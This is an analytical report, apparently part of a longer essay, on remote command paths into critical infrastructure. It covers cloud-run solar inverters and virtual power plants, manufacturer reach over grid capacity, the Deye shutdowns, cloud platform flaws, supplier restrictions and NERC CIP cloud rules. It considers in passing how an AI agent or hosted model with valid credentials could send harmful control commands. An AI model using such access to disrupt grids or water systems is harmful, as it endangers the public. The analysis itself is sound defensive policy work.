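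CISA takes the same view in its August guidance, which Paganini quotes: "internet exposure reduction does not mean disabling necessary remote access". The agency wants owners to remove access they don't need and route the rest through a secure, centrally managed gateway. For modems, the FBI and EPA suggest options such as a private cellular network, which keeps the devices off the public internet but still lets the city's control room reach them.

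A ban could also backfire. If official remote access is slow or forbidden, a contractor with 50 customers has a good reason to install a modem without telling the owner, leaving a connection that nobody monitors. An approved route that works reasonably well removes much of that incentive.

The best objection is that small utilities will run their gateways badly. A VPN device is another internet-facing machine that needs updates and two-factor authentication, and the Polish case shows what can happen without them. Several towns could share a gateway run by a county or state, but a single break-in would affect them all.

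Owners can also separate monitoring from remote control. A one-way link could carry the pressure readings that Plymouth's towers sent. Lift stations that pump automatically based on water level might need remote commands only a few times a year, and an operator could turn on that access when needed. Leaving the PLC's key switch in "Run" gives its program some protection. These measures are inexpensive, but they don't help sites where operators have to send commands all day.

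### Premise 2 and the technician's login

Premise 2, that connections let data out but no commands in, is false at any site with remote access for repair or control. The July attacks also show that an owner can sincerely believe the premise and still be wrong because of a modem that isn't on any drawing.

The PLCs at Braham, Plymouth and Saint-Noël accepted commands from strangers over the internet. The public accounts don't report that AI sent those commands, but an AI agent with the same route and password could have. Where a technician connects through a login, the owner can at least end that access by disabling the account. Some equipment, however, has a permanent connection to its manufacturer, and the owner may not be able to run it properly without one.

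## Solar inverters, batteries and other equipment run from a company's cloud

Home solar panels, batteries and car chargers normally come with a write path from the internet, whereas any such path at a water works is usually one that an owner or contractor added.

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter also adjusts its power output and disconnects if the grid's voltage or frequency strays too far from normal. These functions make it control equipment, even in a home. According to the International Energy Agency commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), the world has almost 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, which supplies nearly 9% of its electricity and could not function without inverters. A car charger is simpler, but a command can still start, stop or slow charging.

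A single home inverter makes no difference to the grid, but one operator can command many such devices together so that they behave like a power station. Such a group is called a virtual power plant. In a July 2025 test in California, more than 100,000 home batteries supplied an average of about 535 megawatts for two hours, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### One command to one inverter

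Suppose a virtual power plant includes 20,000 homes, each with a 6-kilowatt (kW) inverter, and its operator wants less solar power on a sunny Sunday afternoon. A command to one home might travel as follows.

1. When the inverter starts up in the morning, it connects through the household's router to the manufacturer's cloud server and keeps that connection open.
2. Shortly before 1 p.m., the operator's software calculates that this inverter should produce no more than 2 kW. It sends that limit and the inverter's serial number to the manufacturer's server.
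3. The server checks the operator's login and whether the household has joined the scheme.
4. The server sends the limit down the connection that the inverter opened in the morning.
5. The inverter's communication module passes the limit to its controller, which cuts the output from 5 kW to 2 kW.
6. The inverter reports the new output over the same connection.

The router lets the command in for the same reason an outbound-only firewall would, and the inverter comes with software that acts on it.

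Several companies can usually send such commands. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the engineering company DNV for the European industry association SolarPower Europe, lists them. At sites below 1,000 kW, the manufacturer, the virtual power plant's operator and other service providers normally have remote access, and installers can generally reach the systems they fitted. The owner can usually use only the functions in an app. At larger solar farms, manufacturers usually lose direct access once the plant is running, and commands pass through the plant's own SCADA system.

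Optimisation software already issues many of these commands. It calculates the 20,000 separate limits from prices, weather forecasts and the state of each battery, which no employee could do before 1 p.m., while people set the goals and constraints. Some households also use smart-home services to manage their energy, and SolarPower Europe notes that these providers often get full access to the solar plant. Most of this software probably uses conventional forecasting and optimisation rather than a language model. But the server in step 3 checks only the operator's login and the household's membership of the scheme, so the operator could use a hosted model to run step 2 without changing anything in the 20,000 homes.

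### How much one manufacturer can reach

DNV estimated how much inverter capacity each manufacturer could control remotely in Europe. It used shipments from 2015 to 2023, which totalled about 350 GW, and assumed that each company could reach 70% of its devices. SolarPower Europe reports that, on this basis, seven manufacturers could each control more than 10 GW, and 13 could each control more than 5 GW.

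Those counts don't quite match the assumption. Taking 70% of the study's rounded shipment figures gives six manufacturers above 10 GW and 12 above 5 GW. Taking 90%, which DNV thinks is closer to the real share of small systems online, gives seven and 13. The difference is small, but it suggests the published counts are less conservative than they look.

A bigger problem is that the shipments include inverters for large solar farms, which manufacturers usually can't access directly. Huawei shipped 114 GW, and 70% of that is about 80 GW. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, so if Huawei's sales followed the same pattern, the rooftop capacity it could reach would be closer to 52 GW. DNV also assumed that any remote access includes full control, although many brands restrict it. The estimate is best read as an upper range for what a manufacturer, or an intruder in its cloud, could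 do.

Even the lower figure, Huawei's estimated rooftop reach, equals about 35 large conventional power plants. Such a plant rarely exceeds 1.5 GW, and its control system is separate from those of other plants. Germany's SMA, Israel's SolarEdge and Austria's Fronius also each exceed 10 GW on DNV's assumption, so the issue isn't limited to Chinese companies. In an article on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext, Christoph Podewils, who heads the European Solar Manufacturing Council, says that "every inverter manufacturer has access to their inverters via the internet". His group represents European makers, which would gain from curbs on Chinese competitors, but his statement covers its own members too.

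### Half a million inverters

If 500,000 inverters of 6 kW each stopped at once, the grid would lose 3 GW. Continental Europe keeps a fast reserve of that size, enough to cover the sudden loss of its two largest generating units.

A real fleet would usually lose less power, and lose it more gradually. Solar output is zero at night, and on most days clouds, season and roof angle would keep it well below 6 kW per home. If 70% of the inverters were online and each was producing 3 kW, the same command would remove about 1 GW. Some devices would miss the command because of poor Wi-Fi. Others check for commands only every few minutes, which would spread out the loss and give slower reserves time to take over. Home batteries depend less on the weather, but an empty one supplies no power to cut off.

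Losing 3 GW wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. In 2023, two French nuclear units tripped together and the grid lost 2.66 GW. SolarPower Europe reports that the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, from a normal 50, far above the level at which grid operators automatically cut off customers. DNV estimates that a sudden loss of more than 10 GW would most likely start a cascade, but says a more precise threshold would need further research.

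The French case shows that the size of a loss doesn't alone determine whether a grid collapses. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, a question in the European Parliament, notes that Spain's grid collapsed after a 2.2 GW drop and infers that six Chinese vendors with 219 GW between them could shut down Europe's. But investigators attributed the Spanish blackout of April 2025 mainly to a cascade of excessive voltage. DNV's simulations also point to voltage as a concern, because abrupt changes across many inverters could trip the protection of other plants nearby. The detailed results are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check how many inverters that would take.

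### The November 2024 shutdowns

In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. In a joint statement, EG4 Electronics and the inverter developer Luxpowertek described reports of "unauthorized disabling" and said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements (EG4 Electronics, 2024). Both companies compete with Deye, so they had a commercial reason to publicise the episode.

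Deye gave a different account in heise online's *Photovoltaics*. It said only a few inverters had shown the message and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to Deye, the devices regularly check whether they are authorised, and these failed because they lacked the safety certification needed for sale in the US. Sol-Ark, a US company that sells equipment containing Deye's hardware and software, said the units were Deye-branded imports and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

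*Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the technology blog BornCity, says the shutdown also affected the UK and Pakistan and that inverters without an internet connection kept working. Deye told heise that no other region was affected. If the blog is right about the offline inverters, the authorisation check probably depended on a response from a server. Deye could then truthfully say that nobody had pressed a button, even though whoever controlled the server's response could stop the inverters.

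Public accounts don't establish how many devices failed or whether a person at Deye made the decision. They do support the conclusion that software a manufacturer had put in the inverters could disable them against their owners' wishes.

### Undocumented parts and insecure clouds

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US energy officials had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese-made inverters. Reuters did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. The EU Institute for Security Studies later wrote that the components were "designed to allow backdoor communication", but the public evidence doesn't establish that intent. The German broadcaster DW says there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

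Undocumented modems in solar inverters have a plausible innocent explanation. According to SolarPower Europe, manufacturers often fit a second means of communication, such as a cellular modem, for reliability and support, and document it poorly. DNV has looked for back doors in its own security tests and found no direct evidence of an intentional one in a solar inverter. An undocumented modem would still matter, because it could keep working after the owner had blocked the inverter at the router. But a manufacturer has little need for a hidden modem if it can already install new firmware through its cloud.

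Security researchers have published firmer evidence of weaknesses in the clouds. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes flaws in the management platforms of Deye and of Solarman, whose cloud service manages solar equipment from many brands. According to SolarPower Europe's study, the flaws would have let an attacker take over any account on Solarman's platform. The researchers did not find an attack in progress. Bitdefender ties the platforms to 195 GW of solar capacity, which it says is a fifth of the world's solar output. Panels with that capacity might generate 250 terawatt-hours in a year, while the US uses more than 4,000, so Bitdefender's claim that they could power the entire United States is wrong by a wide margin.

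Similar problems affect equipment from American companies. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)* lists flaws in products from EG4, the company that had criticised the Deye shutdowns. One let an attacker who knew a device's serial number guess its PIN. EG4 fixed that flaw on its server in April 2025, which is much quicker than asking every household to install an update. The fix also shows how much an inverter's security depends on the company's server.

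Actual attacks on solar equipment have been minor so far. According to SolarPower Europe, a pro-Russian group called Just Evil stole logins for 22 customer sites in Lithuania and posted them online, but did nothing further with them. PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’* identifies the victims as customers of the energy company Ignitis. In Romania in 2023, solar owners who wanted to sell more power used installers' logins to switch off a voltage setting that protected the grid by reducing their output.

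### What the new restrictions cover

Governments have mostly responded by restricting particular foreign suppliers. The last column of this table is about a 6 kW inverter already on a house, like those in the 3 GW example.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on an existing 6 kW home inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, from May 2025 | Remote access to systems above 100 kW by manufacturers from high-risk countries | None |
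| Texas, 2021 | Contracts that give companies tied to four countries access to critical infrastructure | Probably none |
| EU funding guidance, April 2026 | EU money for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers | None |
| US Covered List, July 2026 | Approval of new foreign-produced inverter models that can connect to a network | None, and updates may continue |

Lithuania's law is the most direct, because it restricts the connection itself. Chinese manufacturers may still sell inverters there, but a third party has to carry out remote maintenance and updates for systems above 100 kW. The IEA says the rules have also applied to existing installations since May 2026, and that some of these need new equipment to comply. Half a million home inverters would together make up 3 GW, but each would fall below the threshold.

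Texas's Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act bars businesses and public bodies from contracts that would give companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to critical infrastructure, including the grid. It makes an exception for access that the customer allows for warranty and support, which are among the main reasons manufacturers connect to inverters.

The European Commission has begun by restricting EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to solar, wind and battery projects, and that the high-risk countries are the same four as in Texas. In pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said that grid-connected projects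 already in the pipeline could go ahead if the Commission heard of them by 1 May and received them for decision before 1 November. Off-grid projects have until April 2027, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commission kept the November date despite warnings from investors and the industry. The IEA expects most rooftop systems to fall outside these limits.

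Broader EU rules may follow. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would exclude high-risk suppliers from key digital infrastructure, according to PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*. A draft that emerged in September would target individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). In October, an expert group advising the Commission recommended curbs on high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026). These curbs, which are still only a recommendation, would cover home inverters.

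The US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced inverters to a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, citing the possibility that foreign firms could turn them off (FCC, 2026). On 20 August, a second notice narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication (FCC, 2026). Products with enough American content are exempt, and manufacturers of other products can apply for conditional approval.

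The US rule denies new models the authorisation they need for sale. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that importers may keep importing and selling models that already have authorisation. The regulator has also waived its restrictions on software updates that protect consumers using those older models. The waiver is sensible because a ban on updates would leave known flaws in place, but it still lets the manufacturer change how the inverter behaves.

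Nearly all these measures depend on where a supplier or factory is located. None of them stops a cloud from commanding inverters. An approved European company could take over a Chinese manufacturer's server in Lithuania and send the same commands to the same equipment, and a rule that bars only hostile countries would allow a model hosted in an American data centre. The IEA also describes an Indian rule based on the location of servers. Since 2025, inverters in subsidised rooftop systems there may send data only to servers in India.

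DNV proposed several limits that would apply whatever the supplier's nationality. One would cap the capacity that any single control system can command, so a company with 20 GW would have to divide it among isolated systems. DNV also proposed installing updates in batches and adding random delays to some commands, so that a whole fleet would not change at once. SolarPower Europe suggests routing commands that start, stop or adjust an inverter through a regulated operator. The grid company in South Australia already requires its own communications gateway at solar sites. A regulated operator could still send a wrong command, but someone outside the manufacturer would have a chance to stop it.

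### Why the industry wants remote control

The solar industry argues that the grid needs these connections more as solar power grows. On a bright spring holiday, factories are closed while millions of panels produce near their maximum, and the excess power can push up local voltages. If nobody can turn the panels down, the grid operator has to cut output elsewhere or disconnect part of the network. Germany's Solar Peak Law of February 2025 already requires installations above 100 kW to have a means of remote control.

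This is a strong case for some form of remote control, but a weaker one for giving it to every manufacturer's cloud. European standards already require inverters to reduce their output automatically when the frequency rises too far, using their own measurements. That response needs no internet connection, but an inverter can't detect from its own measurements that a power line 50 kilometres away is about to overload. A grid operator can detect this, and could send the command to reduce output through a gateway separate from the manufacturer's cloud.

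Manufacturers have a stronger reason to keep the connection for updates. Usually only they can fix a flaw in their firmware, and few homeowners would install the fix by hand. Two attacks on wind companies suggest that temporary disconnection is practical, although professional operators ran the wind farms involved and a house with solar panels has nobody on duty. SolarPower Europe reports that the turbine manufacturer Nordex in 2022 and the service company Deutsche Windtechnik in 2023 cut their remote links after intrusions into their office systems, and the wind farms continued to operate.

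Replacing Chinese suppliers also has a cost, though estimates are fairly modest. The IEA puts the increase at just under 2% of the total price of a large solar project, 3–4% for a typical small system and about 20% for a small system with hybrid inverters or microinverters. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the EU restrictions to reduce new solar and storage installations by 3% between 2027 and 2030 (*EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment*, 2026). Neither estimate covers the effect of doing without remote control, which no government has proposed.

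### Premise 2 in the garage

For cloud-run inverters, batteries and chargers, premise 2 is false by design. The same connection carries readings out and commands in, so a data diode that blocked the commands would also take the device out of its virtual power plant. Premise 4, that a hosted model needs a route from an operator, gives the household little protection. The household gave a company that route when it joined the scheme, and the company decides what kind of software calculates the commands.

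The inverter's own hardware can still limit the damage. DNV recommends a separate protection relay that disconnects the inverter when voltage or frequency goes out of range, whatever the inverter's software does. This relay can protect the house from a dangerous setting, but it won't keep the panels running after a command to stop.

A company can use its cloud to run a 3 GW fleet of devices that are each too small for most grid security rules to cover. The control centre of a single large power station has to meet much stricter requirements, some of which make it hard to use a cloud service at all.

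## Rules on cloud services for grid control systems

The NERC CIP standards for the North American grid keep cloud services out of the more important control systems indirectly, without explicitly forbidding them. The standards set requirements for individual devices and the network boundary around them, and a utility that rents computing from a cloud provider can't show an auditor that it has met those requirements on the provider's machines. Premise 3, that rules keep cloud services out of the control systems that matter most, depends largely on this problem with proving compliance.

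### Devices, a 15-minute test and three impact levels

The basic unit in the standards is a "programmable electronic device", including its hardware, software and data. A device counts as part of a grid control system if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when the device has to operate or operates wrongly, not when an intruder gets in. For example, if someone changes a protection relay's settings in March and the relay fails to trip during a short circuit in July, the relay counts because the harm follows the failure almost at once. A device still counts if it has a spare, because the definition ignores redundancy.

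The test roughly separates fast grid functions from slow ones. A server that sends generators new set points every few seconds meets the test, as does one that sends new base points every five minutes. A program that prepares bids for the next day's market usually doesn't meet it, because the grid would run normally for the next 15 minutes without the program.

Utilities group these devices into systems and give each system one of NERC's three impact ratings. The table below follows *CIP-002-5.1*, an older version of the NERC standard that sets the ratings.

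| Rating | Typical systems |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that oversee or balance the largest parts of the grid |
| Medium | Control centres that run at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection, systems shared across a single power plant of that size, and those at major substations |
| Low | All other grid control systems under the standards, including those at many smaller plants and substations |

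An interconnection is an area in which all the generators run in step, and North America has four.

A system's impact rating largely decides whether a utility can run it in the cloud. According to *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, an article on the power-industry website Energy Central, high- and medium-impact systems are subject to more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements, and a cloud provider won't be able to supply evidence that they have been met. A low-impact control centre can use the cloud today.

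### What an auditor would ask about a rented server

Suppose a utility moves the SCADA software of a medium-impact control centre onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a cloud provider's physical server with other customers' machines. An auditor might start with four questions.

1. Which devices run the software? The provider may move the virtual machine to another physical server overnight, and customers normally can't see which one.
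2. Where is the boundary of the control network? The utility can draw one around its virtual machine, but the provider's staff manage the server underneath from a different network.
3. Who has access to the machines? The utility must check seven years of criminal records for people with access, and the provider may employ thousands of technicians.
4. When did each device last get its security patches? The utility has to check for new patches at least every 35 days, while the provider patches the underlying software on its own schedule.

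A large provider may do all of this better than the utility would, and it can usually supply independent audit reports. But a report on the whole provider doesn't show what happened to the specific machines that ran the utility's software.

Folkerth (2026) concludes in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* that device-based standards "cannot be applied to cloud-based services". Folkerth is a former NERC CIP auditor and is on the team writing new rules, but expresses personal views in these slides.

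The same problem affects security tools. The standards have a separate category for software that controls or monitors access to a control system, and NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* lists it among the categories that can't compliantly use the cloud because of the reliance on physical assets. A utility may therefore find it easier to comply by running an outdated intrusion detector in its own server room than by using a better one in the cloud.

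The standards' age explains much of this. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces the current standards to a set that NERC filed in August 2006, which grew out of a voluntary standard from 2003. FERC, which approves NERC's standards, has acknowledged that they assume hardware and software are on the owner's site.

### Information that may already go to the cloud

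NERC has a separate rule for protected information, such as network diagrams, firewall rules and access lists that someone could use to break into a high- or medium-impact system. Utilities have been allowed to store this information with cloud providers since 1 January 2024. Faulhefer (2026) explains in *BCSI in the Cloud* that the earlier rules required utilities to control access to the place where they stored the information, which they couldn't do in a provider's data centre. The current rules control who can obtain and use the information, and a provider that holds encrypted files without the keys can't use them.

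Using protected information in cloud software was a much smaller problem to solve, since only ten requirements and parts apply by Energy Central's count. Even so, Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* describes modest use, because utilities have had little guidance on what documents an auditor will want. *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026), a set of training slides from Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies, lists weaknesses in shared infrastructure and encryption key management among the risks.

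The information rule also affects the use of hosted AI, although it doesn't open a write path. A model can't analyse a firewall's rules while they are encrypted, so the provider's software must hold them in readable form at least briefly. Faulhefer thinks a provider able to decrypt the data probably has access to it in practice. If so, an engineer who pastes a firewall configuration into a hosted model may be giving its provider access that the utility must authorise beforehand and verify at least every 15 months.

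### A wind operator reaches 1,500 MW

Suppose a company runs nine wind farms of 150 MW each in the same interconnection. The software for its control centre runs in a provider's data centre, and the operators log in from an ordinary office. The wind farms total 1,350 MW, so the control centre is low impact. The company needs a security plan that covers areas such as electronic access, physical security and incident response, and it can meet these requirements in the cloud.

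Then the company buys a tenth farm, which brings the total to exactly 1,500 MW and makes the control centre medium impact. The threshold uses the farms' highest rated capability over the previous 12 months, so calm weather doesn't lower the total. The company has added about 11% to its capacity, and it now has to meet more than 100 requirements and parts instead of keeping one security plan.

The company gets a set period to comply, but extra time doesn't help if the provider can't produce the evidence. The company could build its own server room and move the software there, pay another firm to operate the tenth farm, or decide not to buy that farm.

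Folkerth reports that some smaller operators with cloud-based control centres are already crossing the 1,500 MW threshold as they grow, though the slides don't give a number. More may cross it if they count distributed energy resources, a term that includes rooftop solar and home batteries. Based on their 2025 audits, FERC staff advise utilities to consider these resources when they rate a control centre, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication.

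The threshold also doesn't account for control centres that share a data centre, because utilities rate each control centre separately. If 15 companies each ran 1,400 MW from the same provider's data centre, 21 GW would depend on it, but all 15 control centres would still be rated low impact.

### From one new standard to a second set of rules

NERC's Standards Committee accepted the request for Project 2023-09 in December 2023. NERC's *Comment Report* (2024) contains 40 sets of responses to the request from people at about 85 companies. The committee accepted a revised request in December 2024. Its goal is to write requirements that "enable but not require" cloud services (NERC, 2024).

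The drafting team first tried to cover cloud services in the existing standards and put whatever did not fit into one new standard, CIP-016. NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025) show that in July the team was still asking whether CIP-016 should cover only what a utility cannot configure for itself, and how to treat low-impact systems. According to Folkerth, the existing standards needed too many changes and CIP-016 "would be huge". The team gave up on this approach in August.

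A December 2025 white paper proposed a replacement. The existing standards would stay almost unchanged, and a new "100-series" would be added alongside them with matching numbers, so that CIP-102 would serve the same purpose as CIP-002. A planned CIP-116 would address cloud-specific problems. Folkerth reports that the 45 sets of comments were mostly positive, but that many commenters disliked the idea of keeping two sets of rules indefinitely and wanted a plan for retiring the old one. Commenters also suggested field trials before final approval.

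NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) recommended raising the project from medium to high priority. The team began meeting in person every month, and on 8 July it released drafts of the first four standards for informal comment.

HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells compliance training, describes the CIP 100 series standards in detail. The central definition keeps the 15-minute test but applies it to "cyber services or systems" wherever they run, so nobody has to identify a physical device. Zones and conduits, terms from the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, largely replace the old network perimeter. The requirements are objectives, such as controlling who has access. Each utility writes a security plan that explains how it meets them and which duties fall to the cloud provider, and a senior manager must review and approve the plan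 at least every 15 months.

Utilities would have three options.

1. Keep the existing standards for systems with no cloud component.
2. Use the 100-series for systems with a cloud component, where it would be compulsory.
3. Use the 100-series for on-site systems too, and so run a single compliance programme.

The second option would let the wind operator keep its cloud-hosted control centre after buying the tenth farm if its plan satisfied an auditor.

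### No ballot before 2027

None of this is in force. Folkerth's slides from March gave September 2026 as the target for posting a first ballot, and HSI still expected ballots before the end of the year. About two weeks after the drafts came out, Alrich, whose blog has covered NERC CIP since 2013, wrote in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that the team had conceded balloting would not begin until early 2027, "and perhaps not even then". In late November 2026, Faulhefer still described the 100-series as a proposal.

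The goal is to complete the project by the end of 2027, according to Morgan Lewis. FERC would then have to approve the standards. Alrich thinks they are unlikely to be in use before 2030, and NERC's record supports that estimate. The last major rewrite, version 5, went to its first ballot in early 2012. FERC approved it in November 2013, and it took effect in July 2016. At the same pace, a first ballot in early 2027 would put the new rules into effect in mid-2031. The 100-series could take effect sooner, since utilities that don't use the cloud would have nothing to prepare for.

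Another, less encouraging precedent is NERC's revision of 11 standards to deal with virtualisation. The changes mainly help utilities that run several virtual machines on their own servers. The project's number dates from 2016, and ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) lists 1 July 2028 as the revised standards' effective date, although utilities may adopt them early.

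### The case for letting control centres use the cloud

Supporters of the change argue that the present rules make the grid less secure. The vast majority of vendors' new products are cloud-based, according to a 2020 FERC inquiry cited on NERC's project page. Folkerth gives the example of endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder, whose entirely on-premises versions are becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. A utility that stays out of the cloud will have to defend its most important control centres with tools that their makers are neglecting.

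A cloud detector can also compare activity at one utility with activity at thousands of other customers. An odd login at the utility may be easy to recognise as an attack if the same login has just appeared at 20 other companies.

Cloud services could also improve reliability. A provider can run copies of an application in several distant data centres, so a flood or fire at one needn't stop the application. Many utilities couldn't afford to do this themselves. NERC adds that a grid with more wind, solar and batteries produces more data to store and analyse, which increases the need for computing power.

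These arguments are strongest for security tools and analysis. They give much weaker support for sending a large control centre's commands from a provider's data centre, because a utility could use a cloud detector and keep its SCADA server on site. Endpoint detection software still creates a write path to on-site computers, however, because it can usually disconnect a computer it flags as infected and it accepts updates from its maker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them on their owners' premises.

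### The case for caution

A cloud customer and its provider divide the security work. The provider typically looks after the buildings and physical servers, and the customer looks after its accounts and settings. Each can wrongly assume that the other is handling a task that falls between these. A third company may also be involved, because a vendor that sells SCADA software as a service may rent its servers from another company.

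NERC can penalise the utility but has no authority over the cloud provider. Energy Central's *When you move your BCS to the cloud* says that one of the most important questions the drafting team has to settle is what evidence a provider can supply. Morgan Lewis expects compliance to depend heavily on contracts that require the provider to keep records, share them and support audits. A wind company with 1,500 MW is a small customer for Amazon or Microsoft, so it will probably have to accept whatever records they offer all customers.

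The most serious objection is that one failure could affect many utilities at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours. Nine days later, a configuration error at Microsoft disrupted its Azure cloud for about eight hours. Neither outage is known to have caused a blackout, but few large control centres depended on either provider for real-time control.

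Alrich explains in *Is the cloud safe for the Bulk Electric System?* that if an oil refinery loses its control systems, the damage is mostly confined to the refinery, but if a grid control centre loses them, the disturbance can spread far beyond its own utility. In August 2003, alarm software failed at a utility in Ohio, and the operators didn't realise that they were losing power lines. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. Alrich argues that if the alarm software had been in the cloud, a widespread cloud outage that day would probably have led to the same result.

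Average reliability is a poor guide to the risk of simultaneous outages. Suppose ten utilities run their own control systems, and each system is down for eight hours a year at random times. At least two will be down together for a total of about 20 minutes a year, and all ten practically never. If all ten move to the same cloud provider, and it is down for only two hours a year, each utility has a quarter of its previous downtime, but they all lose their control systems at the same time. Utilities could reduce this risk by paying for a second provider or keeping a simple backup on site, though either would offset some of the savings.

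Auditors and utilities can also disagree about whether a utility has met an objective. Alrich points to version 5, whose drafters left "programmable" undefined because they thought everyone knew what it meant. Utilities and auditors argued about it for years and settled on an understanding that nobody wrote down, so an auditor could change position from one month to the next. The July drafts leave "service" and "system" undefined. One auditor might treat a cloud application as a single service, while another might count each of its hundreds of software components as a separate service. This looks like the easiest objection to address, since the team still has time to define both terms.

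The US Department of Energy takes a middle position in a guide published on 1 December 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes the guide as 244 pages of risks and controls for energy companies considering cloud services for OT, including 56 lists of controls for the provider. The guide does not assume that the cloud suits every use, and its first step ends with a formal decision on whether to go ahead. It has no regulatory force, so it doesn't help the wind operator with its auditor.

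The caution seems justified for real-time control at large control centres, where a shared failure would do the most harm and the benefits are less clear. It is a weaker reason to exclude security tools, as long as the utility controls when they install updates or disconnect a machine. The draft definition would allow both uses and leave each utility to distinguish between them in its security plan.

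### Whether the drafts cover AI

AI is one of NERC's reasons for the change. Buchanan (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, lists AI and cloud usage among the emerging risks that NERC planned to test its standards against, and the roadmap itself names AI as one of the areas where grid companies are adopting cloud systems. The drafts do not appear to give AI special treatment, and none of the eight new terms that HSI explains concerns it.

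The drafts would therefore cover a hosted model only if it met the general definition, which depends on what the utility uses it for.

| Use of a hosted model at a medium-impact control centre | Existing standards | July 2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the next day's demand | Usually outside the 15-minute test | Usually outside it |
| Analysing the control network's firewall rules | Allowed if the utility controls access to the information | No draft yet of the matching standard |
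| Advising operators in real time | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sending set points to generators | Impossible in practice | Possible with an adequate security plan |

Models that give operators real-time advice are hard to classify. An alarm system can count as a control system even though it only informs people, because operators who lose it may miss a fault, as happened in 2003. A model that operators rely on might count for the same reason. A utility could argue that its operators are free to ignore the model, and it isn't clear whether an auditor would agree.

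Model updates are another difficulty. The existing standard on configuration, CIP-010, requires a utility to record a baseline for each system, including its installed software and open network ports, and to authorise any change. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor can change an AI tool's behaviour by updating its model, without changing anything in that baseline. An objective-based rule could address this if the utility's plan required notice and testing before each new version, but the plan might just as well omit these requirements.

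It is reasonable to argue for leaving AI out of the rules, since a detailed rule about today's language models could be obsolete by 2030, and a utility should control access to its generators whatever software sends the commands. But most of these controls check who sent a command and whether anybody has tampered with the system, so a model with a valid login that sends a wrong set point would pass both checks.

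### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of NERC's device-based rules. In March 2024 the NCSC published guidance on cloud-hosted SCADA that leaves the decision to the owner. The NCSC asks owners to consider their reasons for moving, whether their staff have the skills, and whether the software is suitable, since older SCADA programs may not work well in a cloud. The possible designs range from a complete move to a standby copy that staff start only if the main system fails. Assessors judge energy companies covered by Britain's network security regulations on whether they have achieved certain security outcomes. The 100-series would bring NERC closer to this approach.

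Under the European Union's network code on cybersecurity for electricity, in force since June 2024, authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies by how badly a cyber attack on them could disturb electricity flows between countries. These companies must assess their risks and apply minimum controls, with stricter ones for the most critical processes. The code doesn't prohibit cloud-hosted control systems.

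Under EU rules, authorities can identify an outside technology company as critical if a grid company's important processes depend on it. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates cloud providers directly. A European regulator can therefore question a provider directly, while a North American utility has to get the answers through its contract. This solves part of the problem of getting evidence from providers, but it does not stop an outage at one provider from affecting many grid companies.

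### Premise 3 and its expiry date

Premise 3 is close to true for real-time control at high- and medium-impact sites in North America. A utility that moved such a system to a cloud provider's data centre today would almost certainly fail its next audit. This is an unintended result of a definition that NERC adopted before cloud services were common and is now working to replace. If the 100-series takes effect around 2030, utilities will be able to run these systems in the cloud legally.

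The premise is already false for low-impact systems, which make up a large part of the grid. NERC's roadmap finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside medium- and high-impact coverage. NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim called the growing role of equipment outside that coverage "a security risk", the American Public Power Association reported. Any one of these systems can fairly be left out of those that "matter most" in premise 3, but 15 control centres that share a data centre can't be.

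The premise has less support outside the high-voltage grid. US nuclear plants have their own strict rules, but water utilities, factories and companies that run home inverters from a cloud face no comparable limit. The grid rules also bind only utilities, so they don't prohibit an intruder from using a hosted model.

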